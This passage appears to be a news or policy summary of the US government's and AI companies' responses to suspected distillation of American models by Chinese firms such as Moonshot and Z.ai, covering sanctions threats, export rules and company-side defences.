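*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the companies on the list or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation, and describes a narrower response of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American open-weight models. Semafor reports that the US has threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies and that Beijing has vowed to retaliate. November's chip rule formally removed a control on exporting certain model weights that the government had stopped enforcing in 2025.

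The companies themselves have done most of the work against distillation. Anthropic reported in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, up from the 16 million it reported in February. Zhou describes one of Anthropic's defences, which stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning.

Reuters' sources say these defences have slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, and that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation. Chan expects the defences to affect Chinese companies sooner than the chip rule will, because they interfere with the post-training of interim releases, while limits on rented computing power mainly affect the pre-training of the next flagships.
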